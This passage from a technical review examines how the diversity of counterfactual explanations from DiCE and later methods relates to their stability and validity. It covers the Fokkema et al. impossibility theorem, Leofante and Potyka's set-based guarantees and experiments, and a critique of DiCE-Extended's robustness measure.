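Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, used a language model to propose changes to a record and a tree search to choose which proposals to develop further. The aim was to find as many different valid counterfactuals as possible in 30 calls to the language model. Across 400 records from four datasets, the method found an average of 75.2 per record. DiCE's random generator, limited to 10,000 classifier queries, found 21.0.

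DiCE's counterfactuals were simpler than those from the language-model search, changing about two features each rather than about four. They were also further from their nearest neighbours in the set on all four datasets, partly because DiCE's sets were smaller and fewer counterfactuals in the same space tend to be further apart. DiCE took about one second per record, while the language-model search took nearly four minutes.

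The number of distinct counterfactuals depends on how "distinct" is defined. Tabei divided each numerical feature into ten ranges and treated counterfactuals as the same if all their ranges and categories matched. With a weaker language model, the search found 22.3 distinct counterfactuals to DiCE's 21.0 using ten ranges, but 17.3 to DiCE's 18.0 using five.

### Competing measures of diversity

Laugel and colleagues sort definitions of diversity into three groups, based on whether counterfactuals differ in the criteria they satisfy best (such as proximity or sparsity), in their feature values, or in the actions they require. They place DiCE in the feature-value group, the largest in their review. Hypervolume is closer to diversity in criteria, so Furman and colleagues judged DiCE by a measure it was not designed to maximize.

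For the loan applicant, incomes of £55,000, £70,000 and £90,000 are far apart as feature values, but all three require the same action, a pay rise. With the distances used earlier, this set has a DPP score of 0.35, while the set with a pay rise, a longer term and a smaller loan scores 0.29. Counting the features that differ between each pair reverses the order, because the incomes differ in one feature out of three and the other options differ in two. Laugel and colleagues argue that differences in feature values don't in themselves meet a clear user need, except perhaps for developers debugging a model. They also warn that asking DiCE and similar methods for more counterfactuals eventually produces redundant ones.

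Measures based on the same distances can disagree as well. Sets A and C below are the two compared in the account of the DPP score, and set B is new:

| Set | Distances between pairs | Mean distance | Minimum distance | DPP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 3.63 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1, 3, 3 | 2.03 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

Mean distance ranks the sets B, C, A from most to least diverse; minimum distance ranks them A, B, C; and DPP score ranks them B, A, C. The mean can hide a pair of near-duplicates, as in set C, while the minimum reflects only the closest pair.

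Asael and colleagues report all three measures for DiCE and for two versions of their method, which moves DiCE's counterfactuals to the nearest records that satisfy the rules. One version also requires the results to differ from each other. On the larger census dataset, the version without this requirement had the highest mean distance (31.9, against 28.8 for DiCE) but the lowest minimum distance (20.3, against 21.0) and the lowest DPP score (0.90, against 0.99). The differences in distance are no larger than the variation across records and runs, so the ranking by either distance is uncertain.

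Their housing results show more clearly how the DPP score can hide a large difference. Enforcing the rules while still requiring results to differ lowered the score by only 7%, from 0.98 to 0.91, but reduced the mean distance by 45% and the minimum by more than half. Asael and colleagues add up the distances over all features instead of averaging them, so most pairs are already far enough apart for the score to be near its maximum of 1.

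Other papers use these measures almost interchangeably. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) restates DiCE's formula with a general diversity term and gives the average distance between pairs as an example. *DCFO* (2025), which compares explainers for outliers, ranks them by the DPP score alone. It also found that the ten closest counterfactuals from the explainer Baycon were less diverse than ten of Baycon's counterfactuals chosen at random.

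### Five benchmarks without noise

None of the five benchmarks that include DiCE reports results with deliberate errors in a person's record or the training data, or with advice that a person follows inexactly. Only three used a version of DiCE that rewards diversity:

| Study | DiCE generator | Counterfactuals per record | Measure of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothilal and colleagues | Gradient | 1 to 10 | Mean distance; share of features that differ |
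| Yuan and colleagues | Random, genetic, k-d tree | 5 | None |
| Furman and colleagues | Gradient | 10, from up to 100 | Hypervolume |
| Asael and colleagues | Gradient | 5 | DPP score; mean and minimum distance |
| Tabei | Random | As many as the limit allowed | Number of distinct counterfactuals; distance to nearest neighbour |

An explainer can score well on clean data and still be very unstable. It could give an applicant three valid and diverse counterfactuals, then three completely different ones after a clerk's £1,000 error, with the same validity and diversity scores both times. Even repeated runs don't reveal this if a study reports only average scores. DiCE's DPP score on Adult varied by only 0.006 across Asael and colleagues' records and runs, so its sets were about equally spread out, but the same person may have received different advice each time. Yuan and colleagues discuss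 stability as a matter of fairness but did not measure it.

Furman and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence about whether counterfactuals survive a change in the model. In the four datasets tabulated above, the model gave DiCE's counterfactuals an average probability of 0.91 to 1.00 for the desired outcome, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the 2017 method, barely past the decision boundary. DiCE's counterfactuals therefore had more room for a small change in the model, which may be partly because they were farther from the original record. But retraining can move the boundary unevenly, and the study did not include a test with a retrained model.

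The 2020 experiments compared DiCE with and without its diversity term, but not on slightly altered records. Running both versions on such records would have tested the disputed claim that rewarding diversity makes the counterfactuals less stable. Leofante and Potyka later tested DiCE on altered records, but compared it with their own method.

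## Mathematical results on diversity and stability

Researchers have proved that for some models, no explainer that returns a single counterfactual can avoid instability, even if its search is perfect. They have also proved that returning a very large set of counterfactuals prevents part of this instability. They have proved much less about DiCE, which returns only a few.

### Why a single nearest counterfactual can jump

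Suppose a model with two features rejects every record inside a disc of radius 10 and approves all others. For a person inside the disc, the nearest counterfactual is the point on the edge directly outward from the centre. Someone 0.1 to the right of the centre gets the point 10 to the right, and someone 0.1 to the left gets the point 10 to the left. Their records are 0.2 apart, but their counterfactuals are 20 apart.

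Leofante and Potyka use a disc like this to show that there may be no upper limit on how much an explainer magnifies an error. Here the counterfactuals are 100 times as far apart as the records. If the two people were 0.01 from the centre, the counterfactuals would be 1,000 times as far apart as their records.

Most people in the disc don't face such large jumps. At a distance r from the centre, a small sideways error moves the nearest counterfactual 10/r times as far, which is twice as far halfway to the edge and 10 times as far one unit from the centre. If people were spread evenly over the disc, only 1% would be within one unit of the centre. But a boundary with many folds can have many places where small errors cause large jumps.

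### The impossibility theorem

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that the problem extends beyond discs and beyond explainers that look for the nearest counterfactual. They consider any method that gives a person with record x a single arrow φ(x) showing the direction in which to change. For an explainer that returns one counterfactual c, the arrow is c − x.

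They ask whether the arrow can be both continuous and recourse sensitive. Continuity means that the arrow changes as little as one likes if the error in the record is small enough. Recourse sensitivity means that if the person can get a good enough outcome by moving at most a distance δ, the arrow points towards a record y within that distance that has such an outcome, so φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0. This requirement is lenient, because the arrow can have any length and point towards any such record, and it can point anywhere if there is none.

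Even so, for every δ > 0 there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. The proof relies on a few mild assumptions:

- The value of a change depends only on the model's scores before and after it.
- For some pair of scores, the change is good enough and staying put is not.
- The person can change any feature, or only a limited number of features, or can move only in certain directions.
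- The space of records contains a straight line longer than δ along which the person can move, so at least one feature must be continuous.

A model with one feature x and a score of x² shows how the proof works. Suppose people want to raise their score by at least 1 and can move x by up to 2. Moving right by 2 raises the score by 4x + 4, which is enough if x is at least −0.75. By symmetry, moving left by 2 is enough if x is at most 0.75. The arrow showing each person which way to move must therefore point left for everyone below −0.75 and right for everyone above 0.75. If the arrow varies continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no direction, even though moving by 2 either way would raise their score enough.

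Some models do not have this conflict. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the nearest counterfactual never jumps if people can change any feature and the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved records contains only approved records. The toy lender's rule has this property, which is why the clerk's error had such mild effects. The jumps would also disappear if the disc model approved only the records inside the disc. Two refused people 0.2 apart would then get nearest counterfactuals at most 0.2 apart.

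Few practical models are this simple. Adding one quadratic feature to a linear model can bring the conflict back, and Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most decision trees and neural networks. They also warn against dismissing it as rare, because although exact ties between nearest counterfactuals occupy zero volume in the space of records, a small change in the record of anyone close to a tie can abruptly change their counterfactual. In extreme cases, that could be every user. Fokkema and colleagues would put advice that works ahead of continuity if a designer has to choose.

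The most promising solution from Fokkema and colleagues is to return a set of options instead of one arrow. The people just left and just right of the disc's centre could then receive the same set. This idea is only a sketch in their paper, but Leofante and Potyka proved a guarantee based on it.

### Returning every counterfactual within a tolerance

Let m(x) be the distance from a record x to its nearest counterfactual, and choose a tolerance ε. Leofante and Potyka's exhaustive explainer returns every valid counterfactual that is at most ε further away than the nearest one:

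E(x) = all valid c with d(x, c) ≤ m(x) + ε

If two records get the same outcome from the model and are less than ε/2 apart, every nearest counterfactual of one is in the set returned for the other. The proof uses only the symmetry of the distance and the triangle inequality, the rule that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The result therefore holds for any model, whatever the shape of its decision boundary.

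Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are a distance s apart, and let c be a nearest counterfactual of x₁. Going from x₂ to c by way of x₁ gives

d(x₂, c) ≤ s + m(x₁)

The nearest distances of the two records can't differ by more than s either, because each person could travel to the other's record and continue from there. Therefore m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂) + s, and

d(x₂, c) ≤ m(x₂) + 2s

If s is less than ε/2, then 2s is less than ε, so c is within the tolerance for x₂.

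With a tolerance of 1, this solves the problem in the disc. For the person 0.1 to the right of the centre, the nearest counterfactual is 9.9 away, so the set includes every point outside the disc that is within 10.9 of that person. The furthest point on the edge is only 10.1 away, so the set contains the entire edge. The same is true for the person on the left. The two sets differ slightly at their outer limits, but every counterfactual in one is within 0.2 of some counterfactual in the other.

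The drawback is that the set can be very large. With continuous features, it is usually infinite. For the loan applicant and a tolerance of 1, it includes every income from £55,000 to £65,000, along with infinitely many combinations of income, term and amount. With categorical features, the set is finite but can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and approves anyone who changes one particular feature. A tolerance of three further changes then gives 1,160 counterfactuals, nearly all of which add unnecessary changes to the same advice.

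One can present an infinite set by describing its limits instead of listing its members. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists a 2024 method that computes whole regions of counterfactuals. The method ensures that these regions stay valid under small perturbations, but this is a form of survival, not stability.

### Which counterfactuals stay in the set

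The guarantee for inputs closer than ε/2 covers only the nearest counterfactuals. For the others, Leofante and Potyka define a safety measure:

δ = m(x) + ε − d(x, c)

Here δ is the gap between the counterfactual and the cutoff, and is unrelated to the reach in the impossibility theorem. They prove that the explainer keeps a counterfactual whenever the record shifts by less than δ/2. The bound is δ/2 because, in the worst case, the shift moves the record closer to its nearest counterfactual, which lowers the cutoff, and also further from the counterfactual in question.

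If the nearest distance is 2 and the tolerance is 1, the cutoff is 3. A counterfactual at a distance of 2 has a safety of 1, so it stays in the set under any shift below 0.5. One at a distance of 2.8 has a safety of 0.2 and is certain to stay only under shifts below 0.1.

The loan applicant's three options are 0.5, 0.83 and 1.25 away. With a tolerance of 1, the explainer keeps the pay rise for shifts below 0.5, the longer term for shifts below 0.33 and the smaller loan for shifts below 0.125. The clerk's £1,000 error is a shift of 0.1, so all three remain. If the clerk had overstated the income by more than £1,250, the explainer would have dropped the exact record with the £7,500 loan but kept similar ones.

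A hard cutoff can itself make the set of counterfactuals change abruptly. Suppose that a model has one feature and approves values of −10 or below and 10 or above. A person at 0.5 is 9.5 away from the nearest counterfactual, so a tolerance of 1 gives a cutoff of 10.5, which just includes the counterfactual at −10. For a person at 0.51, the cutoff is 10.49 and the counterfactual at −10 is 10.51 away, so it drops out. The nearest counterfactual still in the set is at 10, which is 20 away from the one that was lost. Leofante and Potyka call their guarantee weak for this reason. The nearest counterfactuals stay, but a tiny error can still remove a whole group of alternatives at the edge of the tolerance.

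These results give no guarantee for DiCE. The k counterfactuals it returns need not be within any particular tolerance of the nearest one, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from choosing a different set of k for a slightly different record. The guarantee also doesn't cover Leofante and Potyka's practical algorithm, which keeps a small, varied selection of nearby counterfactuals and which they tested against DiCE. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues credit Leofante and Potyka with the only deterministic guarantee among the methods for input changes, but that guarantee applies to the exhaustive explainer, which nobody could run in full on continuous data.

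### How much a few counterfactuals can help

The disc also shows what a small, varied set can achieve. Suppose that an explainer returns the nearest counterfactual and spaces the others evenly around the edge. Near the centre, a tiny error can rotate the whole set. In the worst case, the rotation places each counterfactual halfway between two of the old ones, at a distance of 20 · sin(90°/k) from both:

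| Counterfactuals returned | Largest change after a tiny error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 |

If the explainer instead returned five counterfactuals bunched around the nearest one, the change could still be almost 20. As Leofante and Potyka's argument implies, more counterfactuals help here only if they are diverse. But the jump remains for any finite k, and the number of counterfactuals needed to cover the boundary equally well grows exponentially with the number of features.

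### Ways that diversity could make DiCE less stable

Four mechanisms could link DiCE's diversity to greater sensitivity, and the evidence for them varies:

| Mechanism | What it would affect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distant counterfactuals land where training data are thin | Mainly survival | Tested for single counterfactuals; only argued for DiCE's sets |
| Each counterfactual's position depends on the others | Stability | The dependence follows from the formula; the harm is only argued |
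| Many sets score almost equally well | Stability | Proved for a single nearest counterfactual; only argued for sets |
| The search starts from random points | Stability | Tested, but the cause is not the diversity reward |

A model's predictions are least reliable in regions with few training records. DiCE's formula has no term for plausibility, so the diversity reward can push counterfactuals into those regions.

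In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the first half of this argument by training seven kinds of classifier on the same data. On Adult, the classifiers disagreed much more where records with the desired outcome were sparse. The trend on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, was the same but less regular. Tan and colleagues then removed the part of their explainer that steers towards dense data. The share of valid results across the seven classifiers fell from 90% to 82% on Adult and from 66% to 50% on a blood-donation dataset. The drop on HELOC, from 76% to 72%, was smaller than the variation between runs.

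Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found that counterfactuals close to real data are more likely to remain valid under other models. They also proved that these counterfactuals require more effort from the person under the original model. However, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) cites a 2022 demonstration that staying close to real data doesn't always make counterfactuals robust.

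These results concern whether counterfactuals remain valid across models, and most cover single counterfactuals rather than sets. They don't show that DiCE's diversity reward pushes counterfactuals into regions with little data, because a counterfactual can be far from the person and still close to many approved customers. An income of £70,000 is further from the loan applicant's than £55,000, but it may be more typical of people whom the lender approves. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, steering counterfactuals more strictly towards dense data moved them further from the original person. These studies did not test whether sparse data also makes sets of counterfactuals less stable when the model is fixed.

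Under the DPP score, a shift in one counterfactual can move the others. In the earlier example with two counterfactuals and the paper's weights, the second scores best when it is one unit beyond the first. If an error moves the first by 0.1, the second also moves by 0.1, so the error spreads to the whole set but doesn't grow.

The same dependence can make a set more stable. In the earlier example, the model approves values of −10 or below and 10 or above. Without a diversity reward, two counterfactuals for a person at 0.1 both end up at 10, and for a person at −0.1 both end up at −10. With the paper's weights, and ignoring the hinge margin, DiCE's loss for the person at 0.1 is 4.95 if both are at 10, 4.45 for the best pair on the same side (10 and 11), and 4.00 for 10 and −10. The pair at 10 and −10 has the lowest loss for both people, so rewarding diversity removes the jump. A gradient search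 might still fail to find it and get stuck at 10 and 11.

Laugel and colleagues describe other methods that generate counterfactuals one at a time and keep each new one away from the earlier ones. In these sets, too, counterfactuals depend on others, but only on earlier ones, so an error that moves one counterfactual can affect all the later ones but none of the earlier ones.

**Near-equal sets.** Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a single nearest counterfactual can jump only where two or more are tied for nearest. Wang and colleagues' point about near-equal sets is the counterpart for diverse explanations. The disc is an extreme example. For a person at the centre, using straight-line distance, rotating a set of counterfactuals around the edge changes neither its proximity nor its DPP score, so the formula scores every rotation equally.

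Asking for more counterfactuals increases the number of possible sets, but it also makes the sets overlap more. With ten equally good candidates, there are 10 ways to choose one counterfactual and 252 ways to choose five. Two random single choices match 10% of the time, while two random sets of five share half their members on average. A larger number of possible sets therefore doesn't by itself mean that the advice changes more.

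*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) provides some indirect evidence on the diversity weight. It used DiCE's counterfactuals to calculate how important each feature was to a prediction, and reports that changing the diversity weight, for example from 1 to 0.25, left these scores almost the same, with correlations above 0.96 on every dataset. But the counterfactuals can differ even when the importance scores stay the same, because two sets may change the same features by different amounts.

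In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) found that gradient searches, including DiCE's, can reach very different counterfactuals after a small change in the record, and that random starting points only partly reduced this problem for DiCE. Random starts can therefore help as well as harm, since a search that always starts from the person's record carries any error in that record into its starting point. The 2017 method is also sensitive to small changes, even though it doesn't reward diversity.

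### How the criterion changes the verdict

Survival is also difficult to define for a set of counterfactuals, because it can mean that all of them stay valid or that at least one does. Suppose that a lender gives an applicant five counterfactuals and then retrains its model. If each has a 0.9 chance of staying valid, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999.

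Adding counterfactuals can only lower the chance that all survive and raise the chance that at least one does. With ten instead of five, the chance that all survive falls to 0.35, and the chance that none survive falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion. A study that compares sets of different sizes can therefore favour the smaller or the larger set depending on which criterion it uses. For someone who has already spent a year acting on one counterfactual, the relevant figure is the chance that this one survives, which is still 0.9.

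Independence is a strong assumption, since one change in the model can affect every counterfactual, as the toy lender's higher threshold did. The table keeps each counterfactual's chance of survival at 0.9 and changes only how the failures are related:

| How the five failures are related | All five survive | At least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A 0.05 chance that all fail together; otherwise independent | 0.72 | 0.95 |
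| Independent | 0.59 | 0.99999 |
| Never two at once | 0.50 | 1 |

Even a modest shared risk removes most of the protection that alternatives provide. In the second row, the chance of losing all five alternatives is one in 20, which is 5,000 times the chance if failures were independent.

Diversity could make the failures of counterfactuals less correlated. Counterfactuals that rely on different features may cross different parts of the boundary, and retraining may not move all of those parts. If each counterfactual is as likely to survive as before, the chance that at least one survives tends to rise and the chance that all survive tends to fall. Critics and supporters of diversity could therefore both be right about the same sets if they measure different chances.

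Bui, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022), in *Counterfactual Plans under Distributional Ambiguity*, use the strict criterion, which they call joint validity, because a person may commit to any of the options. They study linear models whose future weights are uncertain. Given an approximate mean and covariance for those weights, they calculate bounds on the probability that every counterfactual stays valid. For faster calculations, they use a simpler score:

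minimum over j of  (μ · cⱼ) / √(cⱼᵀ Σ cⱼ)

Here μ is the vector of expected weights and Σ is their covariance matrix. The fraction divides a counterfactual's expected future margin above the threshold by the standard deviation of that margin. Because the formula takes the minimum, the counterfactual with the smallest fraction determines the set's score, so adding another counterfactual can never improve it.

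Bui and colleagues then tested DiCE's sets of five counterfactuals on 1,000 models they retrained on shifted data. All five stayed valid in 99.6% of cases for a corrected version of German Credit, 80.1% for small-business loans from a different period and 40.8% for students from a different place. These figures don't measure how reliable each counterfactual was. If we ignore differences between people, 40.8% could mean that each counterfactual stayed valid 41% of the time and all five failed together, or that each stayed valid 84% of the time and failed independently.

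Their own method also rewards diversity through the DPP score, and adds the survival score to the formula. With its highest weights, every counterfactual survived in all three tests. Its sets were more diverse than DiCE's on two of the datasets, with DPP scores of 0.225 against 0.072 for German Credit and 0.380 against 0.089 for business loans. On the student data, its sets were less diverse (0.109 against 0.136) and further from the original records. High diversity and high survival are therefore compatible, at least for linear models.

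The bounds hold only if future models resemble those the calculation allows for. For DiCE's sets on the business loans, the average lower bound on joint validity was 94.6%, well above the 80.1% that Bui and colleagues observed, so the models had changed more than the calculation allowed for. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) argues more broadly that published robustness scores aren't comparable when studies assume different kinds of model change.

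Measures of stability involve a similar choice. Leofante and Potyka define both an average and a maximum set distance. Suppose an error replaces one of five counterfactuals. If the lost counterfactual is 20 away from everything in the new set, and its replacement is 20 away from everything in the old set, the average distance is 4 and the maximum is 20. With one such replacement in a set of ten, the average would be 2, although a person who wanted the missing option would be no better off.

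## Experiments that add noise to the person's record

To test stability, researchers run an explainer on a person's record and on a slightly altered copy, then measure how far apart the two sets of counterfactuals are. Few have done this for diverse sets. The survey by Jiang and colleagues lists five methods for dealing with input changes, only two of which aim for diversity. Leofante and Potyka built one of these two on their mathematical results and compared it with DiCE.

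### Measuring how far a set has moved

Let d(c, S) be the distance from a counterfactual c to the nearest member of a set S. Leofante and Potyka's average and maximum distances between two sets, S and S′, are:

average set distance = ½ · (mean of d(c, S′) over all c in S) + ½ · (mean of d(c′, S) over all c′ in S′)

maximum set distance = ½ · (largest d(c, S′) for any c in S) + ½ · (largest d(c′, S) for any c′ in S′)

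The clerk's £1,000 error does not change the loan applicant's pay-rise counterfactual, but it moves the longer-term counterfactual by 0.27 and the smaller-loan one by 0.35. The average set distance is therefore 0.21, as given earlier, and the maximum is 0.35. If each set has only one counterfactual, both measures equal the ordinary distance between the two counterfactuals, so researchers can also use them to compare DiCE with explainers that return a single answer.

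Both measures compare the old and new sets in each direction, so they count options that disappear. Suppose the explainer returned only the pay rise for the mistyped record. Comparing only from new to old would give a distance of zero, because the pay rise is also in the old set. But two of the applicant's three options are missing from the new set, so comparing in both directions gives an average set distance of 0.51.

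To test an explainer, Leofante and Potyka run it on a record, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the record, and check that the model gives the noisy record the same outcome. They then run the explainer on the noisy record and calculate the distance between the two sets of counterfactuals. They repeat this three times per record.

The protocol lacks a baseline in which the explainer runs twice on the unchanged record. If an explainer's average set distance under noise is 0.33, the noise explains little of that distance when two runs on the same record already differ by 0.30, but all of it when they don't differ. Leofante and Potyka's own explainer makes no random choices, so its baseline would be zero. DiCE's baseline depends on whether it started from random points, which used to be the library's default. Leofante and Potyka ran DiCE with default settings but don't give the version.

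They don't state the size of the noise either, so their results show only which of the two explainers' outputs moved further, not how much DiCE magnifies an error.

### A diverse explainer that moves less than DiCE

Leofante and Potyka approximate their exhaustive explainer, whose sets can be infinite, in four steps:

1. Take all training records to which the model gives the desired outcome, and sort them by distance from the person's record.
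2. Keep only the nearest ones, either a fixed number or all those within a tolerance.
3. Go through these from nearest to furthest, keeping a record only if it differs enough from all those already kept. The difference can be the distance between two records or the angle between the directions in which they lie from the person.
4. For each record kept, search the straight line between it and the person for a closer counterfactual. The search tests the midpoint, discards the half that doesn't contain the crossing it is tracking, and repeats until the remaining stretch is short enough.

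The angle rule counts incomes of £55,000 and £70,000 as the same advice, because both lie in the same direction from the applicant. A longer loan term counts as different advice, because it lies at a right angle to a pay rise. The experiments used a threshold of 0.5 on the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle), which corresponds to 60 degrees.

The last step leaves each counterfactual just past the decision boundary. This makes the advice easier to follow, but a small change in the model could make it invalid. Leofante and Potyka measured the counterfactuals' stability but didn't test how often they stay valid when the model changes.

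They compared the two explainers on five datasets with small neural networks, using the gradient version of DiCE and asking for at most five counterfactuals per record. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.33 means changes that add up to a third of one feature's full range. These are the averages for predicting diabetes and the popularity of news articles, using the sum of absolute differences (L1 distance):

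| Dataset | Explainer | Distance from record | Diversity | Average set distance | Maximum set distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | DiCE | 1.83 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes | Leofante and Potyka | 1.13 | 1.39 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| News | DiCE | 3.59 | 1.91 | 1.73 | 2.59 |
| News | Leofante and Potyka | 2.70 | 3.45 | 0.88 | 1.94 |

Diversity here is the mean distance between pairs of counterfactuals. On the news dataset, DiCE's sets were a little over half as diverse as the new explainer's, yet they moved about twice as far when noise was added to the record. High diversity therefore can't be the whole reason for DiCE's instability, and an explainer can produce sets that are both more diverse and more stable. The new explainer took at most 0.3 seconds, while DiCE took between 73 and 397 seconds, depending on the dataset.

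The third dataset in the published version is no2, which concerns air pollution. Its entry for DiCE's average set distance is 0.87, which must be a mistake because the maximum is 0.47. The value and its spread are identical to those for DiCE's diversity score, so the entry is probably a copying error.

The appendix to the full paper has a usable figure for no2, from a separate run on 50 records that Leofante and Potyka used to tune their own explainer. This run also covers credit risk and spam detection. The last two columns below divide the average set distance by diversity, since a set whose members are far apart has more room to move:

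| Dataset | Diversity, DiCE | Diversity, L&P | Set distance, DiCE | Set distance, L&P | Ratio, DiCE | Ratio, L&P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.29 | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| no2 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Credit | 2.02 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Spam | 8.62 | 0.45 | 3.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.31 |
| News | 2.04 | 3.36 | 1.89 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

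DiCE's sets moved further on all five datasets, but on credit and spam they were also much more diverse. On credit, the two explainers' sets moved about equally far relative to their spread. On spam, DiCE's sets moved less than half their spread, while the other explainer's sets moved more than their full spread. A person who receives the advice may care more about the absolute distance, since it reflects how much the recommended changes differ. The ratio of distance to spread helps check whether an explainer looks unstable only because its counterfactuals are far apart.

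The tuning run also favours Leofante and Potyka's explainer somewhat, because they chose its settings on these records and left DiCE's at their defaults.

### Varying diversity within one explainer

DiCE and the new explainer differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of diversity. Leofante and Potyka come closer to isolating it when they switch off the last step of their own method, which moves the counterfactuals towards the person's record and therefore towards each other. Without this step, the explainer returns the selected training records unchanged.

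| Dataset | Diversity, with and without the last step | Average set distance | Maximum set distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.39, 1.71 | 0.21, 0.22 | 0.51, 0.63 |
| no2 | 0.78, 1.11 | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.33, 0.39 |
| News | 3.45, 4.35 | 0.88, 0.79 | 1.94, 2.14 |

Diversity and the maximum set distance rose on all three datasets, but the average set distance fell on two. Leofante and Potyka describe a slight increase in both measures, which does not match their L1 averages. The standard deviations are often about as large as the averages, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

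The mixed result may arise because, without the last step, the counterfactual is itself a training record, which the noise doesn't change. If the explainer selects the same record before and after the noise, the distance between the two counterfactuals is zero. With the last step, the counterfactual lies on a line that starts at the person, so it shifts a little whenever the person's record does. But when the noise causes a different training record to be the nearest or to pass the filter, the counterfactual moves further without the last step, because the training records are further apart than the points on the lines. Skipping the last step would therefore lower the average distance and raise the maximum.

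Removing the step also increased the counterfactuals' distance from the person (from 1.13 to 1.38 on diabetes), so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

A second comparison in the appendix may be more informative, although Leofante and Potyka don't discuss it in these terms. They ran their explainer with each of the two filters from step 3. With L1 distance, the distance-based filter gave less diverse sets than the angle-based filter on four of the five datasets, and more stable sets on all five. On credit, switching from the angle-based filter to the distance-based one lowered diversity from 0.96 to 0.53 and the average set distance from 0.35 to 0.10. The counterfactuals' distance from the person changed less, from 0.78 to 0.63.

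With straight-line (L2) distance, the pattern mostly reversed. The distance filter gave slightly more diverse sets on three of the five datasets. It gave less stable sets on all five, assuming that the average and maximum were swapped in a news entry where the average is higher than the maximum. In seven of the ten comparisons, the more diverse version was also less stable. One comparison was a tie on diversity, and the two exceptions both came from the spam data.

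This is some evidence for a trade-off between diversity and stability inside a single explainer. However, the paper doesn't report spreads, and the two filters may have returned different numbers of counterfactuals, since five was only an upper limit. The explainer also selects training records rather than using the DPP score. A cleaner test would vary only the strictness of the filter. Leofante and Potyka tried six values between 0 and 0.5, but they report only the results for 0.5 in the paper and posted the rest online.

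### What DiCE-Extended measures

Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz (2025), in *DiCE-Extended*, set out to fix the instability that they attribute to DiCE. They add a third weighted term to the formula, alongside proximity and diversity. It uses the Dice–Sørensen coefficient, a measure of overlap whose name has no connection with DiCE:

robustness = 2 · |c ∩ c′| / (|c| + |c′|)

Here c is a counterfactual and c′ = c + δ is the same counterfactual with a little noise added. Bakir and colleagues convert both to strings of zeros and ones before computing the coefficient. If c has four ones and the noise turns one into a zero, the coefficient is 2 · 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.86. If the noise flips nothing, the coefficient is 1.

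They add noise to the counterfactual rather than to the person's record, although they describe the aim as stability when the input changes slightly. The calculation doesn't include what the explainer would return for a slightly different person, so it doesn't measure stability. An explainer could score 1 on this term and still give two nearly identical applicants completely different advice. The term also doesn't measure whether a counterfactual still works when someone follows it inexactly, because that would require checking whether the model still approves c′.

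The same coefficient could be used to measure stability, by comparing the set of counterfactuals for the original record with the set for a noisy copy. Two sets of five counterfactuals with three in common would have a coefficient of 2 · 3 / 10 = 0.6.

The new term also had very little effect, as the computed robustness changed by about 0.0003 when Bakir and colleagues varied the term's weight from 0 to 1. This might be because converting values to zeros and ones removes the slope that a gradient search needs, unless the code substitutes a smoother function. They settled on a weight of 0.4 and kept DiCE's usual weights for proximity and diversity.

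The main evidence for the extended version is its higher validity. Bakir and colleagues tested four datasets with three kinds of model, a random forest from the library scikit-learn and neural networks in PyTorch and TensorFlow:

| Dataset | scikit-learn, DiCE and extended | PyTorch, DiCE and extended | TensorFlow, DiCE and extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | 0.77, 0.89 | 0.89, 0.97 | 0.88, 0.99 |
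| COMPAS | 0.49, 0.66 | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.49, 0.90 |
| German-Credit | 0.70, 0.45 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.58, 0.99 |
| LendingClub | 0.67, 0.77 | 0.48, 0.76 | 0.58, 0.87 |

Validity rose in ten of the twelve settings. It fell sharply on German-Credit with scikit-learn and very slightly on the same data with PyTorch. A term that barely changes when its weight changes is unlikely to have caused gains as large as the one from 0.18 to 0.58, so the two setups may have differed in some other way.

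The validity figures are also hard to interpret. DiCE's scores are far below the near-100% that its developers found on the same four datasets, and Bakir and colleagues don't say how they calculated validity. For the scikit-learn models, they report that the classifier's accuracy on the counterfactuals was 1.00 on every dataset, while validity was between 0.45 and 0.89. The extended formula assumes a differentiable model, and a random forest has no gradient, so the formula can't have guided the search for that model in the way the paper describes.

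None of this shows that DiCE is stable. It means that the paper that states the criticism most directly doesn't test it.

### Models built to exploit instability

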